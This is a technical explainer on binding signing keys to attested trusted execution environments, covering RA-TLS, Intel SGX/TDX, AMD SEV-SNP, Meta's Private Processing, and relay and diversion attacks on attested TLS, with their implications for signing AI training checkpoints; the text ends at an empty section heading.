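# Keys bound to attested environments in RA-TLS, AWS Nitro Enclaves, Apple Private Cloud Compute and confidential containers, and their lessons for signing training checkpoints

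## What binding a key to an attested environment means

Some processors can run a program in an isolated part of the machine that the machine's operator cannot read, and can issue a signed statement identifying that program. If the program creates a cryptographic key and the statement includes that key, outsiders have reason to believe that anything using the key is that program. Engineers call this binding a key to an attested environment. Cloud companies and, more recently, Apple use it so that customers can send confidential data to a server without trusting the people who run it. The same method could show, years after an AI model finished training, which software wrote a given file of its weights.

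Binding a key to an attested environment relies mainly on two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and signature schemes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. A signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but not who they are, when they signed it, or how many people have a copy of the key. Attestation tries to provide some of this missing information using hardware.

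### Isolated software and signed evidence

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware or a hypervisor isolates part of a computer from the machine's operator. A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a piece of one application, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP isolates an entire virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that only the hardware holds. AMD (2020) treats only its own chip and firmware and the virtual machine itself as trusted, and assumes that everything else, including the hypervisor, device drivers and neighbouring virtual machines, may be malicious and may conspire. AMD says the design does not stop some attacks, including tampering with the memory bus while the machine runs and several kinds of side channel, in which an attacker infers secrets from access patterns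 or timing.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) explains how SGX computes one. The processor logs each step of building the enclave, including the contents, position and security flags of each memory page. The SHA-256 hash of this log identifies the enclave, and changing any page changes the hash. SGX also records a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave for distribution, so a verifier can accept either one exact build or anything signed with a given publisher's key. The second policy still works after software updates, but it requires trusting every program the publisher ever signs with that key.

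The processor fixes the measurement before the enclave runs its first instruction, and AMD's chips likewise hash the initial contents of the virtual machine, so the measurement describes only what was loaded at launch. If the measured program then downloads and runs a training script, the measurement stays the same whatever the script contains. A verifier therefore cannot tell which script ran unless the program puts the script's hash somewhere the verifier will see it.

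Evidence is the signed statement that leaves the machine, which vendors call a report, a quote or an attestation document. It contains the measurement, the platform's firmware version numbers, and a field called the report data, which the software inside the TEE can fill with any data. The platform signs all of this with its attestation key, which belongs to the hardware and which the software inside never handles. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that each AMD chip derives this key from the firmware and microcode versions it currently runs, so a chip running old firmware with known bugs cannot sign as if its firmware were new. AMD publishes certificates for the keys of authentic chips. In the 2013 SGX design, the processor first issued a report that only another enclave on the same machine could check. Intel's "quoting enclave" then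 checked the report and replaced its local authentication code with a signature that anyone could verify.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual names for the parties to remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for instance by granting access. The same organization may be both verifier and relying party. An endorser, typically the chip maker, vouches for the attester's ability to sign honest evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should accept.

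Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange verification. In the passport model, the attester takes its evidence to a verifier once, receives a signed result, and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it chooses. Someone reading a passport result years later depends on the verifier's old judgment, whereas the background-check model lets them judge the evidence afresh. They can do so only if someone kept the evidence, the certificates and enough of the software to know what the measurement refers to.

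### The recipe

Nearly every system that binds a key to a TEE follows the same procedure.

1. Software inside the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It hashes the public key, often together with a nonce (a random number from the checking party, which stops anyone from passing off old evidence as new), and requests evidence with that hash in the report data.
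3. The platform adds the measurement and its version numbers and signs the whole with the attestation key.
4. The software sends the evidence out along with the public key itself.
5. The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key up to the manufacturer, compares the measurement with its reference values, recomputes the hash of the public key and compares it with the report data.

The result is an attestation-bound key. Anati and colleagues described almost the same thing in 2013. In their scheme, the enclave writes a short manifest containing its answer to the challenge and a newly generated public key, then puts the manifest's hash in a 256-bit field of the report. The corresponding AMD field has 512 bits, and AMD's white paper uses a published public key as its example. The hash saves space, since a 2,048-bit RSA public key would not fit in either field.

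The scheme fails if the verifier skips any check in the last step. If it doesn't check the certificates, it will accept evidence that anyone could fabricate. If it doesn't check the measurement, it will accept an attacker's own program running in a genuine TEE. If it doesn't compare the hash with the public key, an attacker can present their own key with someone else's evidence.

Sources disagree about whether the platform's signature is always necessary. Birkholz and colleagues allow unsigned evidence if the channel that carries it authenticates the sender, though they warn that this always creates significant risk. In *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a single-author draft still in progress, Sardar (2026) objects that such evidence has no chain back to the hardware manufacturer, so only the channel's own guarantees remain. Sardar's objection looks decisive for anything a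 reader will check after the channel has closed, because the channel's protection does not extend to a saved file.

### What the proof leaves open

If every check passes, the verifier may conclude only that software with this measurement, in a TEE on a genuine platform, once requested evidence naming this key. Researchers have defeated the recipe both by misdirecting genuine evidence and by extracting attestation keys. Even with the hardware intact, three things remain unproven.

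The evidence does not show that the private key stayed inside the environment, or that it was ever there. A program can put any bytes in the report data field, and the platform does not check what they mean, so the public key could be one that the operator supplied. To rule this out, someone has to read the measured program's source code and confirm that it generates the key itself and never writes it out. Even then, a bug can leak the key. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library disclosed in 2014, let attackers read a server's memory over the network, and a TEE does not protect against a program that sends out its own memory.

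A matching measurement shows that the code is byte-for-byte the same as the code the verifier expected, but not that the code is good. The verifier's grounds for trusting that code depend on where the reference value came from. If the operator supplied it and nobody else can rebuild the program from source and get the same hash, the verifier still has to trust the operator.

Anyone who has a copy of the evidence can present it again later. Birkholz and colleagues list three remedies: a signed timestamp, a nonce, or an identifier that a distributor broadcasts at intervals. Timestamps need a trustworthy clock, and in many TEEs the only clock is outside, under the operator's control. A nonce works well, but only if the checking party picks it. Sardar points out that an attester that picks its own nonce can prepare evidence in advance and present it after its state has changed. A nonce also shows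 freshness only to the party that sent it, because someone reading the evidence three years later cannot know whether the number was unpredictable at the time.

Recent evidence about a key also doesn't prove that the attested environment made a later signature with it. Suppose a TEE produces evidence on Monday, a thief steals its private key on Wednesday, and the thief signs a file with that key on Friday. The signature and the evidence both verify, no matter how fresh the evidence was on Monday.

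### Two jobs for a bound key

Others can encrypt secrets to an attestation-bound key, and only the software in the TEE can decrypt them. This makes key release possible, which means handing a secret to a TEE only after checking its evidence. AMD's example is a disk decryption key that the owner of a virtual machine sends once the machine has passed attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, to a device that passes attestation. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, outline a similar prototype for an encrypted AI model in a rented virtual machine. In all these cases the party releasing the secret is online, so it can send a nonce, check the evidence immediately and refuse. The key can be very short-lived, and a thief who obtains it can decrypt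 any secrets encrypted to it that the thief recorded.

The other job is to sign, either to authenticate a live connection or to vouch for a file. In a live connection, the key signs a fresh challenge that the other side helped create, so the signature only matters for that connection. A signature on a file has to remain trustworthy for longer. If the private key leaks, the thief can sign new files that look genuine. The leak also undermines old signatures, because a reader can't tell files signed before the theft from files signed after it unless something outside the signature establishes its date. The remedy is to delete the private key early, which is possible because old signatures can be verified without it.

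### TLS, certificates and public logs

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects most web traffic. In its current version, 1.3, client and server normally agree on a fresh shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot derive, and the server then signs a hash of the messages so far with a longer-lived private key. The signature assures the client that it shares the secret with the right server and not with someone in between. A thief with the long-lived key can impersonate the server but cannot decrypt old traffic. *Attested TLS* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) notes that TLS provides network security but not endpoint security. It does not show the client what software and hardware are using the key.

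A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, such as a domain. A certification authority signs it after the applicant shows control of the domain, and browsers come with a list of authorities they accept. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues argue in *Separate but Together* that a certificate gives assurance about who administers an endpoint, while attestation gives evidence about what runs there. They want a protocol in which either assurance still holds if the other fails.

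A self-signed certificate is signed with the private key that matches the public key it contains. It shows only that its maker had that private key, so browsers warn against it. But the maker can also put attestation evidence in the certificate, and a client that can verify this evidence doesn't need a certificate authority.

A transparency log is a public append-only record in which anyone can detect a removed or changed entry. The usual construction hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash, which the log's operator signs. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million with about twenty hashes, and can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's. The best-known logs record web certificates, so that domain owners can look for ones they never ordered. A log can contain bad entries, but they are hard to hide if somebody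 looks for them and if readers compare root hashes to check that the operator has shown them all the same log.

### What a signature on a checkpoint is for

Training a large AI model can take months, so the software regularly saves checkpoints in case of a crash. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and often the optimizer state (the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps). To sign one, the software would hash the files and sign the hash, preferably together with a short record of the training code, the data, the step number and the earlier checkpoint the run continued from. Anyone with the files can then recompute the hash and notice a swapped or altered weight.

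With an ordinary signature on a training checkpoint, an auditor has to take the developer's word for what the signed record says. If the key is bound to an attested environment, the auditor has some evidence that a particular program signed the checkpoint, rather than an employee with access to the company's keys. Whether the record is true then depends on what that program does, which the auditor can study. The signature is not evidence that the model behaves well. The auditor may also arrive long after the machine has been scrapped, when it can no longer respond to a new nonce.

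The deployed systems were built for other purposes, so it helps to put the same questions to each:

- What does the binding cover: the key alone, or also the program's configuration, its inputs and the connection or file at hand?
- Who vouches for it? It may be a chip maker, a cloud provider, a certification authority or a public log, and some of these may also be the party under suspicion.
- How fresh is the proof, and can anyone other than the original checking party tell?
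- How long does the private key live, and where does it go when the software stops?
- What does a leak cost, counting both what the thief can do afterwards and what happens to trust in everything the key did before?

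## RA-TLS: an enclave's key inside its own certificate

In early SGX applications, the client and the enclave first ran an attestation protocol to establish a shared secret, and the developer then had to build an encrypted connection from it. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues called this inefficient in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), because TLS does much of the same work and developers already know how to use it. They proposed RA-TLS, which puts the result of attestation into the certificate that a TLS server already sends to every client. They designed it at Intel Labs for SGX, and other companies have since adapted it to other hardware.

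Merging the two stages also ties the TLS connection to the attested enclave. If a client attests an enclave and opens a TLS connection separately, it can't tell whether the connection ends in that enclave. A compromised server could forward evidence from a genuine enclave somewhere else.

### How the enclave makes its certificate

The server runs inside the enclave and goes through these steps before it accepts any connection:

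1. It generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in enclave memory.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the public key and requests an SGX report with that hash in the report data, which the SGX documents call user data.
3. Intel's quoting enclave signs the report, which turns it into a quote.
4. The server sends the quote to the Intel Attestation Service, an online service. Intel replies with a signed verdict on whether the quote came from a genuine enclave on a genuine platform. The reply has a timestamp and, from version 2 of the service, a copy of the quote.
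5. The server builds a certificate around its public key, adds Intel's reply, and signs the certificate with the private key from the first step.

The certificate uses X.509, the standard format on the web, which lets anyone define extra fields called extensions. RA-TLS defines four, which hold Intel's reply, Intel's signature on the reply, the certificate for the key that made the signature, and the certificate of the Intel authority that issued the signing key's certificate.

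This is the passport model of attestation, with Intel as the verifier, so the clients never need to contact Intel themselves.

### The client's four checks

A client that receives this certificate has to do more than the usual validation, which would fail in any case because no certificate authority signed it. Knauth and colleagues give four checks, in this order:

1. The client verifies Intel's signing certificate against the certificate of Intel's authority. This stops an attacker who invents a signing key and passes it off as Intel's. The client must already have a trusted copy of the authority's certificate, since an attacker could put a fake one in the extension.
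2. The client verifies Intel's signature on the reply. This stops an attacker who takes a genuine reply and edits it, for example by changing the measurement.
3. The client hashes the server's public key and compares the result with the report data. This stops an attacker who copies a genuine, unedited reply into a certificate for a key of their own.
4. The client compares the enclave's identity with the values it expects. SGX provides two: MRENCLAVE, the measurement of the exact build, and MRSIGNER, the hash of the publisher's key. This stops an attacker who buys a genuine SGX machine and runs their own program on it, which would pass the first three checks.

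If any check fails, the client must end the connection.

An attacker could still copy the entire certificate, which is public, and the copy would pass all four checks. The TLS handshake would fail, though, because it requires the server to use its private key, which the attacker doesn't have.

A careful client needs two checks beyond these four. Intel could sign a reply that rejects the quote, so the client has to read the verdict as well as verify its signature. The client also has to check that the SGX enclave is not in debug mode, which lets the machine's operator read the enclave's memory. Knauth and colleagues list this mode among the things that the measurement does not cover, so the same program has the same MRENCLAVE in debug mode and in production, and would pass the fourth check either way.

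Later software handles both points. Gramine, an open-source system for running ordinary programs inside SGX enclaves, includes an RA-TLS library. According to Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, the library by default rejects debug enclaves and platforms with outdated security patches. It also checks MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, a product number and a minimum security version. The user must set all four explicitly, but can turn off any of these checks by setting its value to "any". A client with all four set to "any" would accept every production enclave.

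### No change to TLS and no certificate authority

Knauth and colleagues decided against sending the attestation data in a new TLS message, as some other designs do, because that would have required changes to every TLS library. RA-TLS only needs applications to be able to supply their own function for validating certificates, which the libraries they examined already allowed. They built working versions with OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS without modifying them.

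The server makes its certificate before any client connects, so the certificate can't include a nonce, a random number sent by the client. Sardar (2024), in conference slides comparing attested TLS designs, marks RA-TLS as using neither TLS extensions nor an attestation nonce.

Because the server signs its own certificate, it doesn't need a certificate authority. It can make a new short-lived certificate at any time, and needs only a new quote to do so. But a client can then verify only which program it has reached, not whose server it is. If two companies run the same enclave program, the client will accept a certificate from either.

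Operators who want both assurances can have a certificate authority sign the extended certificate, which automated issuance makes fairly easy. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared attested channels by what an attacker would have to steal to impersonate the service. They found that adding a certificate authority to RA-TLS does not create a second barrier, because the authority's signature and the attestation both cover the same key. An attacker who steals that key gains both the domain name and the attested identity.

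The 2018 RA-TLS certificate is also much larger than a typical web certificate, at about 6,200 bytes compared with about 1,100. Most of the extra data is Intel's own certificate chain, which rarely changes, so Knauth and colleagues suggest that clients could get it separately. The size matters mainly for servers that open many short connections, since the certificate accounts for most of the traffic in a handshake.

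### From Intel's online service to local verification

In the 2018 design, clients depended on Intel both to make the chip and to run the service that verified quotes. The service was necessary because SGX originally signed quotes with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a scheme meant to stop websites from tracking people's home computers. Anyone who wanted a quote checked had to register with Intel first. Knauth and colleagues complained that this arrangement suited servers badly and wanted a way to verify quotes without a central service.

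Intel later provided one, the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). In Gramine's description, the quoting enclave generates its own attestation key, and a second Intel enclave on the same machine signs that key with a platform-specific key, for which Intel issues a certificate. A client can then follow the signatures from the quote up to Intel's root certificate on its own computer, using a local cache of Intel's certificates that it refreshes periodically.

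Intel discontinued the online service on April 2, 2025. According to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, many of the products that relied on the service were no longer supported, and more recent ones work only with DCAP. Intel recommended that users move to either DCAP or Trust Authority, its newer hosted verification service. Intel notes elsewhere that the old service could not check quotes from third-generation Xeon Scalable server chips, because those chips do not support EPID.

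An RA-TLS server therefore no longer sends its quote to Intel before building a certificate. Instead, it puts the quote in the certificate for the client to verify. The client must now check whether Intel has revoked any key in the chain and whether the platform has its security patches. If the server includes all the supporting material, the certificate is 11,000 bytes or more.

The client still relies on Intel to make the chip and issue its certificates, but Intel no longer gives the day-to-day verdict on attestations. The client doesn't need to trust the cache's operator either. COCOON, a network of confidential virtual machines with a payment system on the TON blockchain, explains why in *RA-TLS (Remote Attestation over TLS)*. Each client compares the identifier of Intel's root key with a built-in list, so a dishonest operator could withhold certificates but not forge them.

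### Who runs RA-TLS in 2025 and 2026

Several SGX toolkits have adopted the design. In an earlier talk the same year, Sardar (2024) called it widely used and named Gramine, RATS-TLS, and the attested-TLS features of Open Enclave and Intel's SGX development kit. Gramine now puts the quote in a standardized certificate extension and marks its original format as deprecated, but it still writes both into each certificate so that older clients keep working. *RATLS* (Walther, Weinhold and Roitzsch, 2022) presents a separate library for OpenSSL, despite the similar name.

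Newer deployments mostly protect whole virtual machines. COCOON runs RA-TLS on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate a virtual machine as SGX isolates an enclave. The chain of trust barely changes, since TDX quotes also depend on two Intel SGX enclaves and a certificate chain from Intel, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains. COCOON's proxies and workers attest to each other by exchanging and checking RA-TLS certificates. Gu and colleagues describe TNG, an open-source gateway that opens an RA-TLS tunnel and carries an application's ordinary traffic through it. Unlike the original RA-TLS design, TNG doesn't require developers to change their applications.

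Meta is probably the largest user of RA-TLS. In April 2025 it announced Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users apply AI features such as message summaries without showing the messages to Meta. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an RA-TLS session between the phone and the TEE. The virtual machines use AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the phone checks the measurement against a log maintained by another company, currently Cloudflare, and Meta's own services also use RA-TLS with each other. Hui (2026), who works on Private Processing, listed RA-TLS among the topics of a June 2026 talk about running the system at WhatsApp's scale.

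*PRA-TLS* (2026), the most recent extension of the design, concerns the attestation of client applications. A competing IETF proposal, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), moves the evidence into the handshake itself.

### What the quote covers

A basic RA-TLS quote covers the enclave's measurement, its mode, the platform's security version and one public key. It does not cover the domain name, the current connection, or any file the program reads after launch.

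Trail of Bits, a security company, found a serious example of the last problem when it audited Private Processing before its launch. According to the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the virtual machine loaded a file of environment variables after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used one of these variables to load malicious code at startup, and the evidence would have looked normal. Meta now restricts what the variables may contain.

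A program can extend the coverage by hashing more than the public key. Gramine now writes a list of claims, including the hash of the public key, and puts a hash of the whole list in the report data. COCOON has a similar structure that includes only the public key for now, with a timestamp, a hash of the configuration or attestation of the graphics processor suggested as possible additions. Such a list is the natural place to add information when adapting the format for another purpose, since the client can recompute the list's hash and reject any change.

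### A timestamp instead of a nonce

Without a nonce, clients need another way to tell that a quote is recent, and the 2018 design used the timestamp in Intel's reply. Knauth and colleagues expected servers to get a new quote about once a day, and a client could refuse a reply that seemed too old. This also handled revocation, because a server could no longer get a new reply if Intel stopped trusting its platform. Clients that refused old replies would then stop connecting within a day or so.

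But the timestamp showed when Intel checked the quote, not when the enclave produced it. In the procedure Knauth and colleagues describe, nothing prevents a registered operator from resubmitting last month's quote and receiving a reply with today's date. A recent reply was therefore good evidence that Intel still accepted the platform, but weaker evidence that the enclave was still running.

Locally verifiable quotes made this harder, because they contain no timestamp. COCOON's developers point out that the hardware has no access to the current time. Intel's lists of revoked keys and required patches do have validity periods, but those don't show when the enclave requested its quote. The certificate's dates may not help either. Gramine's default certificate is valid from January 1, 2001 to December 31, 2030, so a client can't use its expiry date to detect old evidence.

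COCOON instead issues certificates that last one day. It accepts evidence up to a day old because making a new quote for each connection would add about 50 milliseconds. The one-day limit constrains honest machines but not someone who steals the private key. Because the server signs its own certificate, the thief can put the same public key and quote in a new certificate with today's date, and the quote will still match. Including a timestamp in the hashed claims, an option COCOON's documentation mentions, would prevent this because the thief could not change the timestamp without a new quote.

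Such a timestamp needs a trustworthy clock, and Meta describes one way to provide it on AMD hardware. The virtual machine fetches the current time from an authenticated network source at startup, and the processor gives it a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor cannot influence.

Trail of Bits found that the evidence in the pre-launch version of Private Processing included neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its evidence and TLS keys, then run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta responded by adding to the evidence the random number that each phone sends at the start of a TLS handshake. Every connection then needs its own evidence, so Meta gave up the reusable certificate that the 2018 design relies on. Gu and colleagues classify that design as "periodic" because the operator's policy, not the protocol,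 determines the age of its evidence.

### One key per start, and what a leak costs

The private key normally lasts only as long as the enclave runs. Knauth and colleagues saw no reason to save it, because the measurement, not the key, identifies the server over time, and a restarted enclave has the same measurement with a new key. Not saving the key also makes the source code easier to check, since no part of the program writes it to disk. Knauth and colleagues suggest that long-running servers might also replace the key periodically, with a new quote each time.

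To keep the same key after a restart, an enclave can seal it, which means encrypting it before storing it outside. The processor derives the encryption key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity, so only a matching enclave on the same chip can decrypt the stored key. The developer can use either the exact build or the publisher as that identity. Sealing to the exact build makes the key unreadable after any software update, while a key sealed to the publisher survives updates but can be read by any program the publisher later signs, including one written to export it.

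Sealing also removes the useful guarantee that nobody can use a key after its enclave stops. Stopping the enclave destroys the only copy of an unsealed key, but a sealed key remains recoverable for as long as the chip works and someone has the file.

If the private key leaks while clients still accept its quote, the thief can impersonate the enclave from an ordinary computer. Gu and colleagues show that the thief can also pass each request to the genuine service, so customers get correct answers and notice nothing. Past traffic stays safe if each connection used a fresh shared secret, as TLS 1.3 connections normally do.

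RA-TLS has no good way to revoke a single stolen key. Its certificates are self-signed, so no certificate authority can revoke them. Intel can revoke a platform, but it has no reason to do so when a bug in one customer's program leaks a key. Clients can stop accepting the enclave's measurement, but that also shuts out every uncompromised enclave running the same build. Otherwise, clients must wait until the evidence is too old to accept, which works only if something in the evidence shows its age.

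### A certificate that anyone can check later

Knauth and colleagues point out that once Intel has replied, anyone can verify the link between the public key and the enclave. The verifier doesn't need to contact the enclave, which may have stopped long ago. The certificate is a small signed file that contains the evidence for this link, even though TLS uses it during a live connection.

This brings RA-TLS close to what a signed document needs. If the enclave also used its key to sign a file, a reader with the file, the signature and the certificate could make the same four checks and then verify the signature. The signature would show that the enclave has the private key, so the reader would not need the handshake to prove it.

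The rule about age is harder to apply to signed files. A TLS client can demand evidence from the last day because it knows when the connection is happening. When someone opens a file three years after it was signed, every certificate from that time is old, and neither the certificate nor the signature contains a reliable signing date.

The discontinued Intel service had an advantage over its replacement because Intel signed a timestamp in each reply. A reader in 2030 who trusts Intel's old signing certificate can still tell that a particular key existed by, say, a certain day in 2019, even if the service is no longer running. A locally verifiable quote can't show this because it has no date. It also requires the archive to keep more material: Intel's certificates, revocation lists and patch information from the period, none of which the reader can count on finding in a cache years later.

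## Relay and diversion attacks on attested TLS

An RA-TLS client trusts a server because the evidence contains a public key and the server uses the matching private key in the handshake. This is sound only if the attested TEE alone has the private key and the client doesn't mind which machine the TEE runs on. Relay attacks are possible when the first condition fails, and diversion attacks when the second does. Researchers have found these weaknesses in RA-TLS and several newer designs, and some companies have rewritten their products in response.

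### How a relay attack works

An attacker who can intercept a client's connection might try to pass off an ordinary server as a TEE by requesting evidence from a genuine TEE and forwarding it to the client. This normally fails because the attacker doesn't have the private key, which is also why copying an RA-TLS certificate fails. Weinhold and colleagues note that every design they surveyed resists relay attacks as long as neither the TLS key nor the platform's attestation key leaks.

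If the TLS key has leaked, an attacker can sign the handshake with it while a genuine TEE supplies the attestation evidence. The client's checks all succeed, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker's server, where the attacker can read everything the client sends. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the TEE and get fresh evidence back.

Confidential computing is supposed to let customers avoid trusting their cloud provider. Weinhold and colleagues point out that if the provider's infrastructure handles the TLS private key, the customer has to trust the provider again, because anyone with the key can present another machine's evidence.

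A key can leak through a memory bug such as Heartbleed, or it can be guessable from the start. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) gives the example of AMD's Zen 5 processors, some of which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Software that relied on those numbers might generate a predictable key. A virtual machine restored from an old copy could also generate the same key twice. In both cases the attestation evidence would look normal, because the platform signs the report data without checking how the software made the key. Sardar and colleagues don't claim that either problem has affected an attested TLS product.

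### How a diversion attack differs

In a diversion attack, the client reaches a genuine TEE running the expected program, but on the wrong machine. The evidence is accurate, and the attacker doesn't need to steal a TLS key. The client can't tell whether the evidence came from the machine it meant to reach. Even if the evidence includes a chip's identifier, the client rarely knows which identifiers to expect.

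The client may care because the other machine's owner can take their time attacking its hardware, which would be much harder in a cloud provider's guarded building.

Ordinary TLS prevents this by having a certification authority vouch for the server's name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces the problem to designs that send evidence in place of such a certificate. RA-TLS and an early IETF draft that sends evidence during the handshake both do this. The client can verify that the evidence is intact, recent and tied to the server's temporary key, but it no longer learns whose server it has reached. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the IETF draft "breaks server authentication".

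Keeping the ordinary certificate alongside the attestation evidence would help against diversion. It wouldn't stop a relay if both depend on the same stolen key, as Gu and colleagues showed for RA-TLS with a certificate authority. An IETF draft on use cases recommends that attestation complement server authentication instead of replacing it, and that the evidence be tied to an identifier the infrastructure provider gives the machine.

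### What the formal analyses tested

Most of the evidence for these attacks comes from ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols. A researcher describes the protocol, the attacker's abilities and a security goal in a formal language, and ProVerif tries to prove that the goal always holds or to find a sequence of messages that violates it. It treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable unless the researcher gives the attacker a key, so it can detect flaws in a protocol's logic but not in its code.

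Sardar and co-authors analysed RA-TLS formally in 2024. The broader analysis in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (AsiaCCS 2026) found diversion attacks on both RA-TLS and the IETF draft. *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, ESORICS 2026) covers relay attacks on intra-handshake attestation, also called early attestation, in which the server sends its evidence during the TLS handshake. In conference slides from April, Sardar (2026) explains that the IETF official overseeing the relevant working group had asked for an exhaustive study of this approach. The team started from a model in which they had already fixed the diversion attacks, so that they could study relays separately.

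They tested seven choices of what the TEE puts in the report data. These choices combine four ingredients:

- the random number in the client's first TLS message
- a separate nonce that the client sends for attestation
- the server's public key
- the "early exporter", a value that TLS can compute as soon as the client's first message arrives.

TLS computes its keys in three stages. The client and server first agree on a shared secret, then derive keys to encrypt the rest of the handshake, and finally derive keys to encrypt the application's data. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet defined a goal for each stage. A design meets a goal if the client can be sure that the evidence it accepted belongs to the TEE with which it shares that stage's key.

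| What the evidence covers | Where it is used | Shared secret | Handshake key | Application key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | – | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's revised design, an industry reference project | Fails | Fails | Fails |
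| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | Version 6 of the IETF draft | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' own proposal | – | Meets | Meets | Fails |

The combination that the products used fails all three goals. The attacker can see both the nonce and the public key, and can get a genuine TEE to attest to the same values. Meta had revised its design after Trail of Bits found that evidence could be reused. The revision makes old evidence useless, but it doesn't stop someone with a stolen key from relaying new evidence.

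No early design met the third goal, and Sardar and colleagues argue that none could. TLS derives the application keys from a record of the handshake that includes the server's closing message. Early evidence is sent before that message, so it can't cover the application keys, which don't exist yet. The argument looks sound, although they call the goal unachievable in one place and say in another only that it may be. It is less clear what an attacker gains if a design misses only the third goal, since the application keys derive from the same shared secret.

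Sardar and colleagues analyze connections in which only the server authenticates itself and both sides contribute fresh key material. They make no claims about connections in which the client also authenticates.

### Putting the shared secret into the evidence

Weinhold and colleagues proposed a remedy, TLS+RA, at USENIX ATC 2025. Sardar was a co-author, and five of the eight authors had also worked on the IETF draft with the relay weakness. They acknowledge the weakness in their paper and explain that the draft ties evidence to the TLS key for compatibility with a related IETF proposal.

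In TLS+RA, the server keeps its ordinary certificate and signs the handshake with its ordinary key. Separately, the TEE hashes the shared secret together with the handshake messages so far, which include the client's attestation nonce, and requests evidence containing that hash. The client also has the shared secret, so it can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the evidence.

A relay attacker needs one connection to the client and another to the genuine TEE. Each connection has its own shared secret, which depends on random numbers that the attacker doesn't choose. The hash in the TEE's evidence depends on this secret, so it doesn't match the hash the client computes, and the client ends the connection. Hashing only the handshake messages would not be enough, because the attacker can see them.

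The certificate and the evidence can then fail independently. If the TLS key leaks, the client can still verify what software it has reached. The thief can only run the same software in a genuine TEE of the same kind, which is a diversion attack. If the platform's attestation key leaks but the TEE's isolation holds, the certificate still identifies the server's owner. Weinhold and colleagues assume that an attacker obtains one of the two keys but not both.

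TLS+RA adds little time to the handshake on server hardware. On a virtual machine with AMD's SEV-SNP, generating the evidence took 6 milliseconds. With a simulated one-way delay of 80 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, the handshake took about 5 percent longer than plain TLS. A separate security chip attached to a Raspberry Pi took 210 milliseconds to generate its evidence, which made the handshake about 1.3 times as long with the same delay. TLS+RA doesn't slow down the connection after the handshake.

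TLS+RA requires a small change to the TLS library. OpenSSL normally lets an application get values derived from the session's keys only after the handshake finishes, so Weinhold and colleagues added a function that supplies the hash earlier. Because the evidence is still sent before the server's closing message, TLS+RA should also fail to meet the third goal in the ProVerif study.

### Attesting after the handshake

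A client can avoid the ordering problem by completing a normal TLS handshake first, so that all the keys exist before the TEE produces its evidence. The client then sends its nonce through the encrypted connection, and the TEE returns evidence containing a value derived from the session's keys. TLS libraries can already supply such values. Sardar and colleagues believe this approach can meet all three goals.

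They also see other advantages. The client can ask for new evidence later in a long connection, when the TEE may have loaded more software. The server can authenticate the client before revealing details of its own hardware and firmware, which an early design sends to anyone who connects.

The disadvantage of post-handshake attestation is an extra network round trip, which roughly doubles the wait because a TLS 1.3 handshake normally takes one. Weinhold and colleagues implemented it for comparison, and on SEV-SNP it took more than twice as long as plain TLS once the network delay reached 10 milliseconds each way. At 80 milliseconds each way, the extra round trip adds 160 milliseconds. This delay is negligible for a service that keeps connections open for hours, but noticeable for an app that opens a new one for every request.

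### From disclosure to fixes

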